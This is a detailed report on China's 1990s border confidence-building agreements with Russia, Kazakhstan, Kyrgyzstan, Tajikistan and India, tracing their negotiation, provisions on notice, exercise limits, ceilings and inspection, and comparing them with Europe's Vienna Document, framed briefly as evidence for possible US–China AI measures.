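# China's Border Confidence-Building Agreements with Russia, Central Asia and India

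## The two borders and the agreements made about them

China's border confidence-building agreements are treaties from 1990 to 1997 that restrict what armies may do near China's land frontiers. One set covers the border with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, the four states that inherited the Soviet Union's frontier with China. Its main texts are the Shanghai agreement of April 1996 and the Moscow agreement of April 1997. The other set consists of two accords with India, from September 1993 and November 1996.

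The northern agreements set numerical limits on the soldiers and tanks each side may keep near the border, and each side's officers visit the other's units to check compliance. The agreements are still in force. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026) records that China's foreign minister wrote to the joint body that oversees them in April 2026 to mark thirty years since the Shanghai signing. The Indian accords provided for ceilings on forces but gave no numbers, and the two governments never agreed on any. In 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on that border.

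The same government in Beijing signed both sets of agreements within a few years, so comparing them can help show when it has agreed to give notice of its military activity, to limit it, and to let foreign officers inspect it. This matters to people concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence because many measures that the United States and China might discuss in talks on AI take the same three forms. The terms China has accepted for its army are indirect evidence of what it might accept for AI.

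### The northern border

The Soviet Union and China had fallen out politically by the early 1960s, and their quarrel extended to the border. An 1860 treaty between tsarist Russia and imperial China had set part of the border along the Ussuri River. Moscow held that the boundary ran along the Chinese bank, so every island in the river was Soviet. Beijing considered the treaty one of the "unequal" ones that Russia had imposed on a weak China, and claimed the islands.

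The Soviet military build-up began four years before the fighting of 1969, although accounts of the period often present it as a response to that fighting. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA, the Soviet Union had 14 divisions along the border in 1965, only two of them ready for combat. By 1969 it had between 27 and 34, about half of them combat-ready, with 270,000 to 290,000 men. A 1966 defence treaty allowed it to station troops in Mongolia, and from 1967 it deployed nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles. China had more divisions, about 59, but they were lightly armed and had no motor transport.

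The fighting of 1969 began on 2 March, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards and killed a number of them on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that Russians call Damansky. The two sides fought there again on 15 March with much larger forces. The archives are incomplete, but the Soviet side probably started this second battle in retaliation. Gerson argues that Mao Zedong meant the ambush as a limited blow to deter a Soviet attack by showing that China would resist. Soviet leaders took it as proof that China had become more aggressive.

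Over the following months Moscow combined offers of talks with hints that it might use nuclear weapons, above all against China's nuclear facilities. Beijing dismissed the hints until late August, when the director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such a strike. China then agreed to negotiate. Its leaders soon began to fear, on little evidence, that the Soviet Union would use the talks as cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October Mao and the central leadership had left the capital, and on 18 October China put its small nuclear force on full alert, the only time it has done so, according to Gerson. Neither government could reliably learn what the other's forces were preparing to do.

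The build-up continued long after the crisis. In 1986 CIA analysts estimated that a ten per cent cut in Soviet ground and air forces opposite China would remove 60,000 to 70,000 troops, which implies a total of more than 600,000. Talks on better relations opened in 1979, stopped after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and resumed in October 1982. China named "three obstacles": Soviet support for Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, the Soviet troops massed along the Chinese and Mongolian borders, and the occupation of Afghanistan.

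Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, began to address these demands in a speech at Vladivostok on 28 July 1986. He announced that six regiments would leave Afghanistan by the end of the year. He said that Moscow and the Mongolian government were considering withdrawing a substantial part of the Soviet force in Mongolia, and he offered to discuss a matching reduction of land forces with China. He also said that the border on the Amur River could follow the main shipping channel, a major change from the old Soviet claim that the border on the Ussuri ran along the Chinese bank. He offered almost nothing on Cambodia.

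The CIA's *Possible Soviet Initiatives Along the Chinese Border* (1986), a memorandum of the following month, noted that no top Soviet leader had publicly endorsed such force reductions since the build-up began. It thought Moscow could safely make them, because even after a ten per cent cut Soviet ground forces would keep a decisive local advantage over some 1.7 million Chinese troops with less firepower and mobility. It judged that a strip free of regular troops would be a far greater burden. Even one 30 kilometres deep would have forced the Soviet Union to move about seven divisions, dismantle its border fortifications and leave long stretches of the Trans-Siberian Railway unprotected, while China's main forces already stood 100 to 200 miles back from the border. The same rule for both sides would therefore have required much more of Moscow than of Beijing, and this difficulty returned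 when the two governments had to choose a zone for their agreements.

The concessions came in small steps. Negotiators resumed boundary talks in February 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Is Serious About Pacific Area* reported a Soviet plan to withdraw 10,000 soldiers from Mongolia that year, and called it "hardly a major move" because 40,000 would stay. By mid-1988 the Soviet Union had also begun to leave Afghanistan and had said it would work for a Vietnamese withdrawal from Cambodia. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *End the past and open up the future*, the official Chinese account, credits this progress on the three obstacles with making normal relations possible. Gorbachev visited Beijing from 15 to 18 May 1989 and met Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, and the two governments issued a joint communiqué. Talks on troops and confidence-building began that November.

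The two governments negotiated the boundary alongside the military talks, and in 1991 they signed an agreement on its eastern part. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese, Soviets Sign Border Pact, Bypass Disputed Island* reports that the agreement does not mention Zhenbao. Leaving it out let the diplomats settle most of the line without first deciding who owned the island, where soldiers from both sides had died.

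### The Indian border

India and China went to war in October 1962 over two stretches of their Himalayan frontier. In the west they disputed Aksai Chin, a high desert through which China had built a road between Xinjiang and Tibet. In the east they disputed the land south of the McMahon Line, a boundary that British India and Tibet drew in 1914 and that China rejects; most of that land is now the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. Chinese forces attacked in both places on 20 October and broke the Indian defences. A month later China declared a ceasefire on its own and pulled its troops in the east back across the McMahon Line, but it kept Aksai Chin. No peace treaty followed, and the two countries still have no agreed border.

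The undemarcated Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory. The two governments disagree about where it runs in several places.

The next serious confrontation was in the Sumdorong Chu valley, near the point where India, China and Bhutan meet. In the summer of 1986, Indian personnel found that Chinese troops had occupied a site in the valley that India regarded as its own. India flew soldiers to the heights above the valley, both armies brought up large reinforcements, and by the spring of 1987 people spoke openly of a second war. The crisis eased over the following months without a battle, although the two armies kept troops close to each other in the valley for several more years.

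In December 1988 Rajiv Gandhi became the first Indian prime minister to visit China since Jawaharlal Nehru in 1954. He and his hosts agreed to improve relations in other fields while they sought a boundary settlement, and they set up a joint working group of officials to pursue one. This process led to the accords of 1993 and 1996. The visit improved India's relations with China in roughly the way Gorbachev's visit improved the Soviet Union's five months later, but no troop withdrawals on the Soviet scale came before Gandhi's.

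### What the agreements are made of

A confidence-building measure is a step states agree to take to make military activity more predictable and less threatening. Under the Shanghai agreement, for example, a side puzzled by something across the border may ask for an explanation, and the other must answer within seven days, or two in an emergency. The full text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996).

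A notification measure requires a state to tell the other side about a military activity, usually in advance and when the activity exceeds a stated size. Under the Shanghai agreement, a side planning an exercise with more than 25,000 participants within 100 kilometres of the border must give written notice at least ten days before it starts, but is still free to hold it.

A limitation measure restricts the size, number, location or frequency of a state's forces or exercises. The same agreement bars exercises with more than 40,000 participants in the zone along the long Russian–Chinese border east of Mongolia. West of Mongolia, where China borders a short stretch of Russia and the three Central Asian states, the limit is 4,000 participants or 50 battle tanks.

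Unlike limits on exercises, a ceiling restricts the forces stationed in the area all year. It is the maximum number of personnel or weapons of one category that a side may keep in an agreed area. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*, the Moscow agreement allows Russia and the three Central Asian states a combined 3,900 tanks in the border zone, and China the same number.

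A ceiling is of little use to a government that cannot tell whether its neighbour respects it, so the parties need data and verification. In a data exchange, each side reports its own numbers. The Shanghai agreement requires this by 15 December every year, with figures for the coming 1 January, and forbids either side to publish what it learns. Outsiders can therefore know the ceilings without knowing the declared strengths.

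Verification means checking conduct against the agreement. In mid-August 2017, for example, a Chinese team and a team from the other four states inspected each other's border forces, as China Daily (2017) reported, citing the Chinese army's newspaper. Unlike a friendly visit, a compliance inspection of this kind is one the host must accept. The Shanghai agreement alone does not impose this duty. If one side still has doubts after the other has answered its questions, the side that answered may invite it to come and look but does not have to.

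### The agreements side by side

The table lists the five agreements in the order they were signed. Singh's *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China* gives the dates and places of the two agreements with India.

| Agreement | Signed | Parties | Area covered | Notification | Numerical limits | Data exchange | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | 24 April 1990, Moscow | Soviet Union, China | Soviet–Chinese border area; exact zones left to later talks | Left to later talks | Left to later talks | Left to later talks | Left to later talks |
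| India–China accord of 1993 | 7 September 1993, Beijing | India, China | Along the LAC | Yes, for exercises above a size still to be agreed | Promised; no numbers | No | Verification left to later talks |
| Shanghai agreement | 26 April 1996, Shanghai | China; Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | Mainly 100 km on each side of the border | Yes | Yes, on exercises; no ceilings on standing forces | Yes, every year | No; visits by invitation only |
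| India–China accord of 1996 | 29 November 1996, New Delhi | India, China | Along the LAC | Yes, for exercises of more than about 5,000 troops | Exercises of more than about 15,000 troops to be avoided; ceilings promised without numbers | Promised, as a basis for the ceilings | No |
| Moscow agreement | 24 April 1997, Moscow | China; Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | 100 km on each side of the border | Yes, for temporary rises above the troop ceiling | Yes, ceilings on troops and weapons | Yes | Yes |

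The row for 1990 is nearly empty because that agreement set out principles for a later negotiation. The *Internal Soviet Guide for Planned Sino-Soviet Border Security Negotiations in 1990* (1990), a planning paper written soon after the signing, lists four issues as still open: the weapons to reduce, the zones, the procedure for exchanging data and the means of monitoring.

In both northern agreements, the four former Soviet states form one side, called the Joint Party, and China is the other. A ceiling of 3,900 tanks "for each side" therefore allows China up to 3,900 tanks and the four states up to 3,900 in total.

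The northern agreements are less sweeping than some press reports at the time suggested. The Shanghai agreement requires no withdrawal. It forbids the parties to deploy new military units, apart from border troops, within 10 kilometres of the line, but units already there may stay. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, nevertheless described it as "demilitarizing" the former Soviet frontier and leaving a band on each side to border guards. The Moscow agreement does require reductions, but only of some forces. Business Standard (1997), citing the Interfax news agency, reported Russian government experts as saying that it would not affect strategic missiles, long-range aviation or the navy.

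China signed the second Indian accord seven months after the Shanghai agreement and five months before the Moscow one. While Chinese diplomats were settling exact ceilings for the northern border, they signed a text with India that left the ceilings blank. A general change of policy in Beijing over the decade therefore cannot explain the difference.

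## The negotiations of 1989 to 1996 and the 1990 guiding principles

The troop talks grew out of the boundary talks. During the boundary negotiations of 1969 to 1978, Chinese delegates accused the Soviet Union of massing a million men along the frontier and aiming nuclear missiles at China. Soviet delegates tried to negotiate over the accusation but failed. The Russian diplomat Vitaly Vorobyov, in *Россия и Китай* ("Russia and China", 2017), thinks no other result was possible while China was openly split from Moscow politically. The two governments made troops a separate subject only at the end of the 1980s.

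By then the two countries' armed forces had already worked together once. The Chinese delegation at the boundary talks had proposed a joint aerial survey of the border. In both countries only the military did such work, so each side had to let the other's survey aircraft fly over its territory. Vorobyov calls this the first peaceful cooperation between the two defence ministries. China itself had thus proposed a form of military openness, though a narrow and practical one.

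Soviet and Chinese leaders agreed at their May 1989 summit to cut their border forces to the minimum that normal good-neighbourly relations required, according to Our China Story's *24 April 1997*, a Chinese account of the talks. The negotiations that opened that November were meant to carry out this agreement.

### What each side asked for

The second round of talks ran from 8 to 23 February 1990. The Wilson Center's *Round Two Negotiations on Working Out an Agreement About the Guiding Principles* (1990), a translated Soviet chart from that round, lists three disputes, with each side's position and a proposed solution. Soviet officials drew up the chart for their own use, so the solutions are Soviet drafts and the Chinese positions are given as Moscow understood them.

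The largest dispute was over where the reductions should apply. China wanted a comparatively narrow zone extending about 200 kilometres on each side of the border. The Soviet Union wanted the depth to depend on where each side's main forces stood, so the zone would extend further into the country that kept its troops further back.

A zone of equal depth on both sides would have burdened the Soviet Union far more than China. The CIA had reported in 1986 that Soviet forces and the Trans-Siberian Railway lay close to the border, while China's main forces were well back from it. Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, the main cities and military centres of the Soviet Far East, are also within 100 kilometres of the border. Vorobyov adds that the terrain on the Russian side leaves only a narrow belt where troops can be stationed, often right beside the border, while Chinese troops have room to spread out.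 If the CIA's estimate still held in 1990, a zone of 200 kilometres would have covered most Soviet forces in the Far East but only the nearest of China's main forces.

The chart's solution was to make reductions in "comparable geographic zones" whose dimensions the parties would settle later, with an additional agreement for regions with special conditions. The Wilson Center's *Draft Versions of Article 4 of Soviet-Chinese Border Security Negotiations* (1986) contains four drafts of the article on zones, which show how far Soviet negotiators were ready to go beyond that. (The archive's date must be wrong, since the talks began in 1989.) One draft leaves all dimensions for later, another adds that the depth must take account of each side's security interests, and a third specifies an "agreed depth" on each side. The fourth, marked as the extreme position, provides for equal depth.

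Even this last draft was a smaller concession than it seemed. According to a footnote, equal depth would apply in the west, where the two armies' deployments were comparable. In the east, where they were not, Moscow would invoke the clause on special conditions, so China would not have secured its principle on the long eastern section, where it mattered most.

The second dispute was about what counted as a reduction. The Soviet Union wanted the agreement to mention withdrawal, and China wanted the word removed. The chart gives no reasons, but China probably objected because withdrawn tanks could return by rail. Under the proposed wording, which omitted "withdrawal", the parties would reduce equipment by "destruction, dismantling, or conversion for civilian use or by other means". According to a note in the chart, "other means" includes withdrawal, so the Soviet Union could still have withdrawn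 equipment as it had planned.

China also wanted the reductions to cover military facilities, while the Soviet Union wanted to exclude them. The Soviet draft moved some way towards the Chinese position. Under the draft, when a formation was reduced, its facilities would become unusable for their purpose or pass to civilian use by dates agreed by both sides. Facilities belonging to units that stayed would not be affected.

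China's position on all three points would have required larger concessions from the Soviet Union than from China, because the Soviet Union had more near the border to scrap and dismantle.

### The guiding principles of April 1990

The Soviet and Chinese foreign ministers signed the agreement on guiding principles in Moscow on 24 April 1990, during a visit by the Chinese premier, Li Peng. The two governments accepted the aim of mutual reductions and confidence-building but did not fix any cut, although a Washington Post report carried by the Roanoke Times, *THE SOVIET UNION AND CHINA SIGNED AN AGREEMENT* (1990), described it as an agreement for more troop cuts.

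One provision of the military agreement did take effect at once. It required both sides to observe the status quo at the border strictly, keep order there and prevent violations, according to a clause quoted by the historian Alsu Tagirova in *Defining the Borderlands* (2022). The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had also proposed a separate status-quo agreement for the places where the line was still in dispute, but China eventually decided that it did not need one. Its diplomats had spent much of the 1970s arguing over a similar temporary document, and Tagirova suggests that they did not want to do so again. The military agreement still required both armies to respect the status quo while negotiations over the disputed sections continued.

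The zones were still undecided after the signing. In the *Internal Soviet Guide for Planned Sino-Soviet Border Security Negotiations in 1990*, Soviet officials planned to agree first on which forces and weapons to reduce, then exchange data, and then negotiate the zones. The size and timing of the cuts, confidence-building measures and monitoring would come last.

This order would have benefited Moscow, because the proposed data exchange covered whole military districts, the large regional commands of both armies. China would have reported its forces in the Lanzhou, Shenyang and Beijing districts, including troops hundreds of kilometres from the Soviet border. The Soviet Union would also have reported on three districts, but not on the Maritime Territory, the province around Vladivostok, which borders China.

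The officials expected China to propose exchanging data only within the narrow zones of 100 to 200 kilometres that it had "repeatedly mentioned". A narrow zone suited China because it limited few Chinese troops and kept most of the Chinese army out of the data exchange. The parties finally chose a depth of 100 kilometres on each side, the bottom of the Chinese range.

A year later China proposed putting everything into one general agreement. The Wilson Center's *Third Round of Soviet-Chinese Negotiations*, a Soviet memorandum from April 1991, reports that China wanted this agreement to follow the 1990 principles and add a political pledge that the forces in the border regions would not attack each other. Each side would write a draft, and they would start combining the two in Beijing in mid-June. The Chinese delegation expected the work to take much time and effort. The Soviet negotiators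 recommended accepting the plan, which fitted their existing instructions.

### From two parties to five

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before the two sides had finished that text. China now had four neighbours on the western section instead of one.

Beijing had worried about such an outcome for some time. Tagirova records that when boundary talks on the western section began in 1988, the head of the Chinese delegation asked whether the Soviet republics would recognise what Moscow agreed to, and was prepared to continue only if they would. Moscow brought Kazakh officials into the talks that year, and its ambassador in Beijing later proposed a committee of the leaders of the republics bordering China.

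After independence the four states formed a joint delegation for the boundary talks with China, but each negotiated its own stretch of border. The Central Asian states relied on Russian documents and advice, since Russia had the archives and the experienced negotiators. The four states used the same arrangement when the troop talks resumed in 1992, and this is the origin of the Joint Party in the later agreements.

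The arrangement spared China from starting again with three new governments and gave those governments a stronger partner. It probably mattered more in the troop talks than in the boundary talks, because a boundary can easily be settled country by country, while a balance of forces between China and Tajikistan alone would have made little sense.

The five states agreed on troop reductions late in 1996. The Independent's *Russia and China agree to reduce border forces* reported 22 meetings over seven years, or about three a year. Soviet planners in 1990 had wanted four or five rounds a year, each lasting four to six weeks. The newspaper noted that diplomats had settled most of the boundary five years earlier and that troop reductions had proved "more intractable".

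The dispute over zones and the Soviet collapse each account for part of the delay. Vorobyov also points to verification. He writes that monitoring the zone and checking compliance were entirely new to the Central Asian states and China, and that military openness was itself a sensitive subject. Moscow had by then accepted inspections under its arms treaties with the West, but China had no comparable experience.

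Meanwhile, the forces under negotiation were shrinking. In 1989 about 500,000 Soviet soldiers faced at least as many Chinese, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, and Gorbachev had promised to withdraw 200,000 of them by the end of 1990 without asking China for anything in return. Outsiders could not say how much of the withdrawal had taken place, but a Western diplomat thought the Chinese were satisfied. Vorobyov likewise says both sides' forces shrank of their own accord during the talks. China was already getting much of what it had asked for, which may have made an early treaty less urgent.

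The parties gave up on a single agreement and wrote two, one on confidence-building and one on force reductions, so they could sign the first at Shanghai in April 1996 while still negotiating force levels. The Shanghai agreement includes China's 1991 non-attack pledge, and its preamble, in the text circulated by the United Nations, names the 1990 principles as its guide. In a joint statement of 25 April 1996, also circulated by the United Nations, Russia and China promised to conclude the reduction agreement quickly. A Russian source quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Statement on the Sino-Russian Border* called the reduction talks friendly but "complicated".

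### The boundary settlements

China at first wanted to settle the whole Soviet border at once. Early in 1989 it offered to give up its claim to 27,000 square kilometres in the Pamirs, the high mountains of Tajikistan, if the Soviet Union made concessions on the islands near Khabarovsk. Shevardnadze advised his colleagues to accept. But nationalist movements were growing across the Soviet Union, and that October the Politburo, the ruling party's top committee, ruled out concessions in either place. Moscow proposed signing what the two sides had already agreed and leaving the rest for later.

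China protested and suspended the boundary talks. The troop talks still opened in November 1989, and the ministers signed the guiding principles before the boundary negotiators met again. Tagirova attributes China's return to the boundary talks partly to an uprising at Baren in Xinjiang in April 1990, which made China's need for a quiet border with Soviet Central Asia more urgent. Chinese leaders also thought that if the Soviet Union broke up, its smaller successors would be easier to deal with.

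The May 1991 agreement covered the eastern section except for the islands near Khabarovsk and a shoal in the Argun River. In September 1994 Russia and China agreed on their border west of Mongolia, which the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported was 34 miles long. Kazakhstan signed its first boundary agreement with China the same year, followed by Kyrgyzstan in July 1996 and Tajikistan in 1999.

The table shows which places were still disputed when the five states signed the Shanghai agreement in April 1996 and the Moscow agreement in April 1997. Tagirova lists the same places as disputed in 1991.

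| Stretch of China's border | First boundary agreement | Open in April 1996 | Open in April 1997 | Last boundary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, east of Mongolia | 1991 | Islands near Khabarovsk; Abagaitu shoal in the Argun | The same | 2004 |
| Russia, west of Mongolia | 1994 | Nothing | Nothing | 1994 |
| Kazakhstan | 1994 | Chiefly the Sarychildy River area and the Chogan-Obo pass | The same | 1998 |
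| Kyrgyzstan | July 1996 | Whole line without an agreement; main dispute near the Bedel pass | Area near the Bedel pass | 1999 |
| Tajikistan | 1999 | Whole line without an agreement; disputes at the Uz-Bel and Karazak passes and the Markansu River | The same | 2002 |

Tajikistan's last boundary agreement with China dates from 2002, although Vorobyov writes that the Central Asian states closed all their boundary questions with China during the 1990s. Tagirova puts the complete settlement of the former Soviet border as late as 2012. The Pamirs took longest because no treaty had ever fixed a boundary there, and the two states had only a provisional line of contact.

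Politicians in the Russian Far East also resisted carrying out the signed agreements, because marking the eastern line meant handing several parcels of Russian land to China. Yevgeny Nazdratenko, governor of the Maritime Territory, travelled to China with President Boris Yeltsin in April 1996. The Jamestown Foundation reported that he afterwards called the discussions of the subject there "morally difficult". The Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed the protests. Russia and China did not finish marking their border until 2008, eleven years after they had agreed on how many troops each could keep beside it.

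## The 1996 Shanghai agreement: notice, limits on exercises, and observers

The Shanghai agreement restricts what armies do near the border but does not limit their size. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cooperation Pact Signed by Russia, China*, Boris Yeltsin said at the signing ceremony that countries in this part of the world were making "concrete commitments" to one another for the first time. Many of the provisions set specific numbers and deadlines. Others, including many of those on openness about exercises, are voluntary or apply only if the other side does the same.

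The newspaper's summary of the pact was stricter than the pact. It included a duty to report troop movements within 60 miles of the border and a duty to re-aim any weapons targeted on the other signatories. In the English text circulated by the United Nations, the reporting duty applies only from 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and there is no duty to re-aim weapons.

Most of the numerical rules apply within 100 kilometres of the border on each side, and some differ between the sections east and west of Mongolia.

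### Limits on exercises and deployments

Article 4 begins by banning exercises directed against the other side. The agreement has no test for whether an exercise is "directed against" the other side, so a government accused of breaking this ban can deny it more easily than it could deny exceeding the numerical limits.

Exercises on the eastern section may involve no more than 40,000 participants, and each side may hold only one a year there with more than 25,000. The eastern section has no tank limit. On the western section, an exercise may have no more than 4,000 participants and no more than 50 battle tanks, so 3,000 soldiers may not exercise there with 60 tanks.

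The agreement gives no reason for this tenfold difference, but geography probably explains much of it. A limit of 4,000 on the eastern section would have stopped Russian forces from holding large exercises near their bases at Khabarovsk and Vladivostok.

Stricter rules apply close to the border. Within 15 kilometres, no more than one regiment may take part in live firing during an exercise. Within 10 kilometres, neither side may deploy new military units other than border troops.

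The translations differ on this last rule. The UN General Assembly's *Lettre datée du 13 mai 1996, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1996), the French version of the same document, omits the word "new". Without it, the rule would bar all combat units except border guards within 10 kilometres, and any already there would have had to leave. RFE/RL's account of a demilitarised border would fit that reading. Only the Russian and Chinese texts are authentic, so neither translation is conclusive, but the English reading fits the rest of the agreement better. Article 2 lists the measures the parties undertake, and neither translation of it mentions a withdrawal. The five states were also still negotiating force reductions separately.

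River warships face tighter rules than land forces. Under Article 7, a naval combat vessel may enter the zone only temporarily. It needs no consent from the other side to help after a natural disaster or to pass through without causing damage. On the eastern section, Russian vessels may also enter without consent to use the shipyards at Khabarovsk, Blagoveshchensk and elsewhere for repairs, refitting or scrapping, and to take part in national holiday celebrations in Khabarovsk and Blagoveshchensk. Any other visit requires prior agreement, and each side may have no more than four such vessels in the zone at once.

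A state must give written notice of even a single vessel's entry, stating the purpose, type, number, dates and location, including geographical coordinates. The English text sets the deadline as "within a period of seven days", which could mean before or after the vessel enters. The UN General Assembly's French text requires notice at least seven days in advance. The French is more likely to be right, because the article has a separate rule for emergencies that allows notice at any time before the vessel enters.

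### Notice of exercises and troop movements

Article 5 makes notice compulsory in three cases:

- an exercise in the zone with more than 25,000 participants;
- the temporary entry into the zone of at least 9,000 troops, or at least 250 tanks, from outside it;
- a call-up of at least 9,000 reservists in the zone.

The notifying government must send the written notice through diplomatic channels at least ten days ahead. The notice must state how many people and how many units of regimental size or larger are taking part. It must also give the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces of 122 millimetres or more, military aircraft, helicopters and tactical missile launchers, and explain the purpose, timetable and area of the activity and the level of command in charge. The receiving government can then compare the announced activity with what its own intelligence services observe.

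The duty to announce exercises rarely applies, however. Exercises large enough to require notice are allowed only on the eastern section, where each side may hold one a year. An army could train there all year with 20,000 soldiers at a time without notifying its neighbour, provided the soldiers already belonged to units in the zone.

The duties to announce troop arrivals and reserve call-ups have much lower thresholds and apply along the whole border. They also cover more worrying activity, because a state preparing a large attack would probably need more soldiers than it normally keeps near the border, and would have to bring them in or call them up.

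Notice is voluntary for exercises of at least 9,000 people or 250 tanks, inside or outside the zone, so a state that does not give notice of one does not break the agreement. The English text has the odd wording that the parties "shall, on a voluntary basis, notify one another".

The agreement requires only "timely" notice, with no set number of days, if a military activity may harm the other side, or if an emergency calls for moving at least 9,000 troops or getting the other side's help.

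### Observers

Article 6 sets three thresholds for inviting officers from the other side to observe an exercise. The host must invite them if the exercise has at least 35,000 participants. If it has at least 25,000, the host must invite them on a reciprocal basis. If it has at least 13,000 participants or 300 tanks, invitations are voluntary and reciprocal, and this provision also covers exercises outside the zone.

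The agreement does not define "reciprocal". The natural meaning is that a state must invite observers as long as the other side does so for its own exercises of the same size. The French translation omits the word from the rule for exercises of 25,000 or more, which would make invitations mandatory whatever the other side does. The rule for 35,000 would then be pointless, since every exercise of that size would already require an invitation. The English version is therefore probably correct.

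The invitation must arrive at least 30 days before the exercise starts. It must give the starting date, the length of the exercise and of the observers' programme, the arrangements for travel and lodging, and the equipment that the observers may use. The invited side must answer at least ten days before its observers are due; otherwise, the host may assume that nobody is coming. No more than six observers may attend. They pay for their travel to the point of arrival, and the host pays for their stay.

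At an exercise, observers must follow the host's rules on where they may go. They can judge whether the exercise looks like the one announced, but they have no right to count tanks elsewhere.

The table combines these rules for exercises on the eastern section by troops already stationed in the zone.

| Participants | Permitted? | Notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9,000 | Yes | None, unless tanks reach 250 (voluntary) | None, unless tanks reach 300 (voluntary) |
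| 9,000 to 12,999 | Yes | Voluntary | None, unless tanks reach 300 (voluntary) |
| 13,000 to 24,999 | Yes | Voluntary | Voluntary and reciprocal |
| 25,001 to 34,999 | Once a year | Compulsory | Reciprocal |
| 35,000 to 40,000 | Once a year | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Over 40,000 | No | – | – |

An exercise with exactly 25,000 participants triggers the reciprocal duty to invite observers but not the duty to give notice. The unconditional duty to invite observers covers only exercises with between 35,000 and 40,000 participants, so it can arise at most once a year for each side.

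### Data, dangerous incidents and questions

Under Article 3, the parties exchange data each year on the personnel and main weapons of the ground forces, air forces, air-defence aviation and border troops in the zone. The first exchange was due 60 days after the agreement entered into force. The agreement includes a list of the categories to report, but the text circulated by the United Nations omits it.

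The secrecy clause in the same article covers all information that the parties exchange or receive in carrying out the agreement, including notices of exercises and answers to questions as well as the troop numbers in the data exchange. The duty of secrecy continues even if the agreement ends.

Secrecy probably made the exchange easier to accept, because China could inform its neighbours without informing the United States or the public. It also makes the agreement hard to study, because nobody outside the five governments can count the notices given since 1996 or compare them with the exercises held.

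Article 8 deals with accidents. Troops must act with caution near the border, and the parties must try to keep exercises, flights and ship movements from becoming dangerous. During live firing, they must take measures to keep bullets, shells and missiles from landing on the other side. They may not use lasers or radio jamming in ways that injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. If an incident occurs, the parties must stop the activity that caused it and establish what happened, and the state responsible must compensate for the damage under the ordinary rules of international law. These duties have no size threshold, so they apply to patrols as well as to exercises of 40,000 troops.

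Article 9 sets out an equally broad procedure for questions. A side may use it when something across the border is unclear, or when it doubts that the other side is keeping the agreement. The other side must answer within seven days, or within two in an emergency. If the answer does not satisfy the side that asked, that side may ask again or propose a meeting. The agreement sets no deadline for the second answer and leaves the two sides to negotiate where to meet.

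Visits to the site remain voluntary, and the inviting side decides how many people may come and on what conditions. A government hiding something would have to answer the question, but it could lie and then refuse a visit. The procedure works best for misunderstandings, where both governments want the facts known, and an unexplained AI incident could be one.

If doubts remain, the agreement provides no court or arbitrator to settle them. Under Article 13, experts can meet in each capital in turn to discuss how the agreement is working, but only when the parties agree to a meeting. The agreement has no end date. Either side can end it on six months' written notice, and any of the four states in the Joint Party can leave on the same terms. It stays in force as long as China and at least one of the four remain.

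### The European model

Much of the Shanghai agreement closely resembles the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules for Europe. The rules developed from a conference in Stockholm that ended in 1986, and the participating states adopted new editions in 1990, 1992 and 1994. China was not among those states. The other four signatories at Shanghai were: the OSCE's *Венский документ 1992 года* (1992), the Russian version of the 1992 edition, names Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan among the 48 participants. (The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or OSCE, is the later name of the conference that produced the document.)

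The 1992 edition of the Vienna Document, in the OSCE's English text, requires notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, if the forces form a division or at least two brigades or regiments. It requires invitations to observers from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The 1994 edition, also published by the OSCE, was the latest when the five states met at Shanghai. It keeps these figures and also requires both notice and invitations from 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. The Shanghai agreement uses the same figures for troops and tanks, but makes notice and invitations at those levels voluntary.

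| Subject | Vienna Document, 1992 and 1994 | Shanghai agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory notice of exercises | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | Above 25,000 participants |
| Compulsory notice of troops arriving from outside the zone | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 42 days | 10 days |
| Invitations to observers | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory from 35,000; reciprocal from 25,000; voluntary from 13,000 or 300 tanks |
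| Exercises above 40,000 | One every two years | None in the zone |
| Exercises above 25,000 and up to 40,000 | Three a year | One a year on the eastern section; none on the western |
| Answers to questions | Within 48 hours | Within seven days, or two in an emergency |
| Inspection | A state cannot refuse, within a yearly quota | By invitation only |

The Shanghai agreement is much weaker than the Vienna Document on openness. It requires neither notice nor observers for an exercise of 20,000 soldiers from units already in the zone, whereas the Vienna Document would require six weeks' notice and invitations to all the other participating states. The Vienna Document also requires each state to send the others, by 15 November, a calendar of the notifiable exercises it plans for the following year, and the Shanghai agreement has no similar requirement. The Shanghai agreement is stricter in one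 small respect, because it makes no exception to its ten-day rule for surprise drills, which the Vienna Document lets a state announce as they begin.

The Shanghai agreement sets stricter limits on the size and number of exercises than the European rules do, but only within 100 kilometres of the line. In that zone, it bans exercises with more than 40,000 soldiers and allows fewer with more than 25,000. The European limits apply to a state's exercises across the whole area the document covers. China can hold exercises of any size, as often as it likes, outside the Shanghai zone, so the agreement probably restricted its army less than the European limits would have.

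The Shanghai agreement and the Vienna Document also share a deadline: states exchange figures by 15 December for the following 1 January. Both let a state invite others to look at an activity that worries them, with the host setting the conditions and paying the costs inside its own territory. Only the Vienna Document adds that the host should allow "the maximum amount of openness and transparency".

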